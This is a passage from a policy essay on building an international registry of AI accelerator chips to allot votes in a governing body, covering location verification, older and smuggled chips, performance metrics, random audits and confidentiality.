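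The record is weakest while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar notes that timed signals offer limited visibility during those weeks, so the registry would depend on the same shipping papers as the coffee system. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to close this gap by having employees watch the production run and follow the crates to their destination. That is expensive, and the employees could be bribed. Combining signals with a central list, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends, would at least expose a chip that never arrived.

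### Chips without a record

Millions of accelerators are already in use, and some have no key that can sign a location report. Owners could register those chips by serial number, and inspections could replace the signed reports. Poor records of older chips would soon matter little if sales of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than three years old would then make up only about 6% of all compute ever sold.

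By the same arithmetic, a registry that never removed scrapped chips would overstate a country's compute only slightly while growth lasted, since Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If growth stopped, the error would become large. With constant sales and a four-year life, an eight-year-old registry would list twice the true stock. A simple remedy is to drop any chip that stops responding for a few months. Resale is less of a problem because a chip number claimed by two countries would be visible immediately, though the body would still need a way to decide between their claims, as the ICO did with Vietnam's two sets of figures.

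Chips owned by non-members don't affect anyone's share if only members have votes. But a member might import accelerators from a non-member whose factories don't register them. A registry could open a record when such a chip entered a member's territory, much as importing countries issued papers for non-member coffee. That record would be easier to fake, since no factory would have confirmed it.

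Small owners matter less for allocating votes than for arms control. *The Closing Window* warns that chips spread among many small buyers are hard to track, and proposes steering those buyers towards cloud services. If each vote represented around 15,000 H100-equivalents, a body could ignore offices with one or two servers unless a single country had thousands of such offices. The body would still have to define which chips count as accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes gaming chips and ordinary processors, and a member with many of either might well object.

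### Which measure of performance

Counting all chips equally would favour countries with weaker chips. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If votes were allotted by number of chips, with no limit or basic votes, China would have 180 votes instead of 100.

The draft treaty's H100-equivalent is an obvious alternative. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance score of 15,824. Anyone can check this from the data sheet. But the H200 has almost exactly the same score, so its owner would get no extra votes for having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which makes the chip better for many tasks and more expensive.

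Other measures would give different results. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs finished models accounts for memory and the links between chips. On that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Ratings can also overstate a chip's performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* shows Huawei overtaking Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, but cautions that the ratings may not match performance in practice.

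The ICO tolerates the same difficulty in its conversion factor for instant coffee, but that factor has changed little in decades, while a new accelerator comes out every year, so the comparison is limited. A body could fix each model's score when the model goes on sale and never revise it. That would be crude, but members could predict their votes, and a manufacturer could lobby only once over each score.

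### Secrecy and exposure

A full registry would contain every large AI company's chip purchases, which competitors would want to see. The registry could keep those details confidential, like the cocoa organization's contract lists, and publish only national totals, but members would then have to trust the totals without being able to check them.

Random sampling could reduce that problem. Suppose a country registers 100,000 accelerators and 5% of them don't exist. If an auditor physically checks 60 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 95%. If only 1% were fake, the auditor would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Other members would learn the result but nothing about the owners. The visits would have to come with little warning, because an operator who knows the date can move hardware around beforehand. Rehman, who disclaims any legal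 expertise, makes this point about the "periodic" inspections in the Chip Security Act.

Some sites would stay closed to any auditor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities. An AI body could let members withhold sensitive data, as the tin agreement did, on condition that undeclared chips earn no votes. Most countries would then lose votes by keeping chips secret. But the United States, with 72% of the compute and a two-thirds limit on votes, could leave out more than a fifth of its chips and still have the maximum 666 votes.

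Disclosure can also be dangerous. Forethought mentions strikes on data centres among the threats that countries might make if the United States pursued such a project alone, and a list of sites would help anyone planning a strike. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping the addresses and telling the body only the country, though the list could still be stolen. Registering chips to gain votes could also bring their owner under other rules. The draft treaty, for example, counts as few as 17 H100s in one place as a covered cluster.

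Owners of diverted chips would have the most to lose from registering them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through universities, Southeast Asian intermediaries and concealed ownership, and people on such routes are unlikely to register a serial number that the manufacturer can look up. The body could promise to keep its records from export-control officials, but the United States would probably not accept that, because American companies design most of the chips and Nvidia is already building its location tool around BIS audits. Without such a promise, a country with many smuggled chips would probably keep them off the list and give up the votes.
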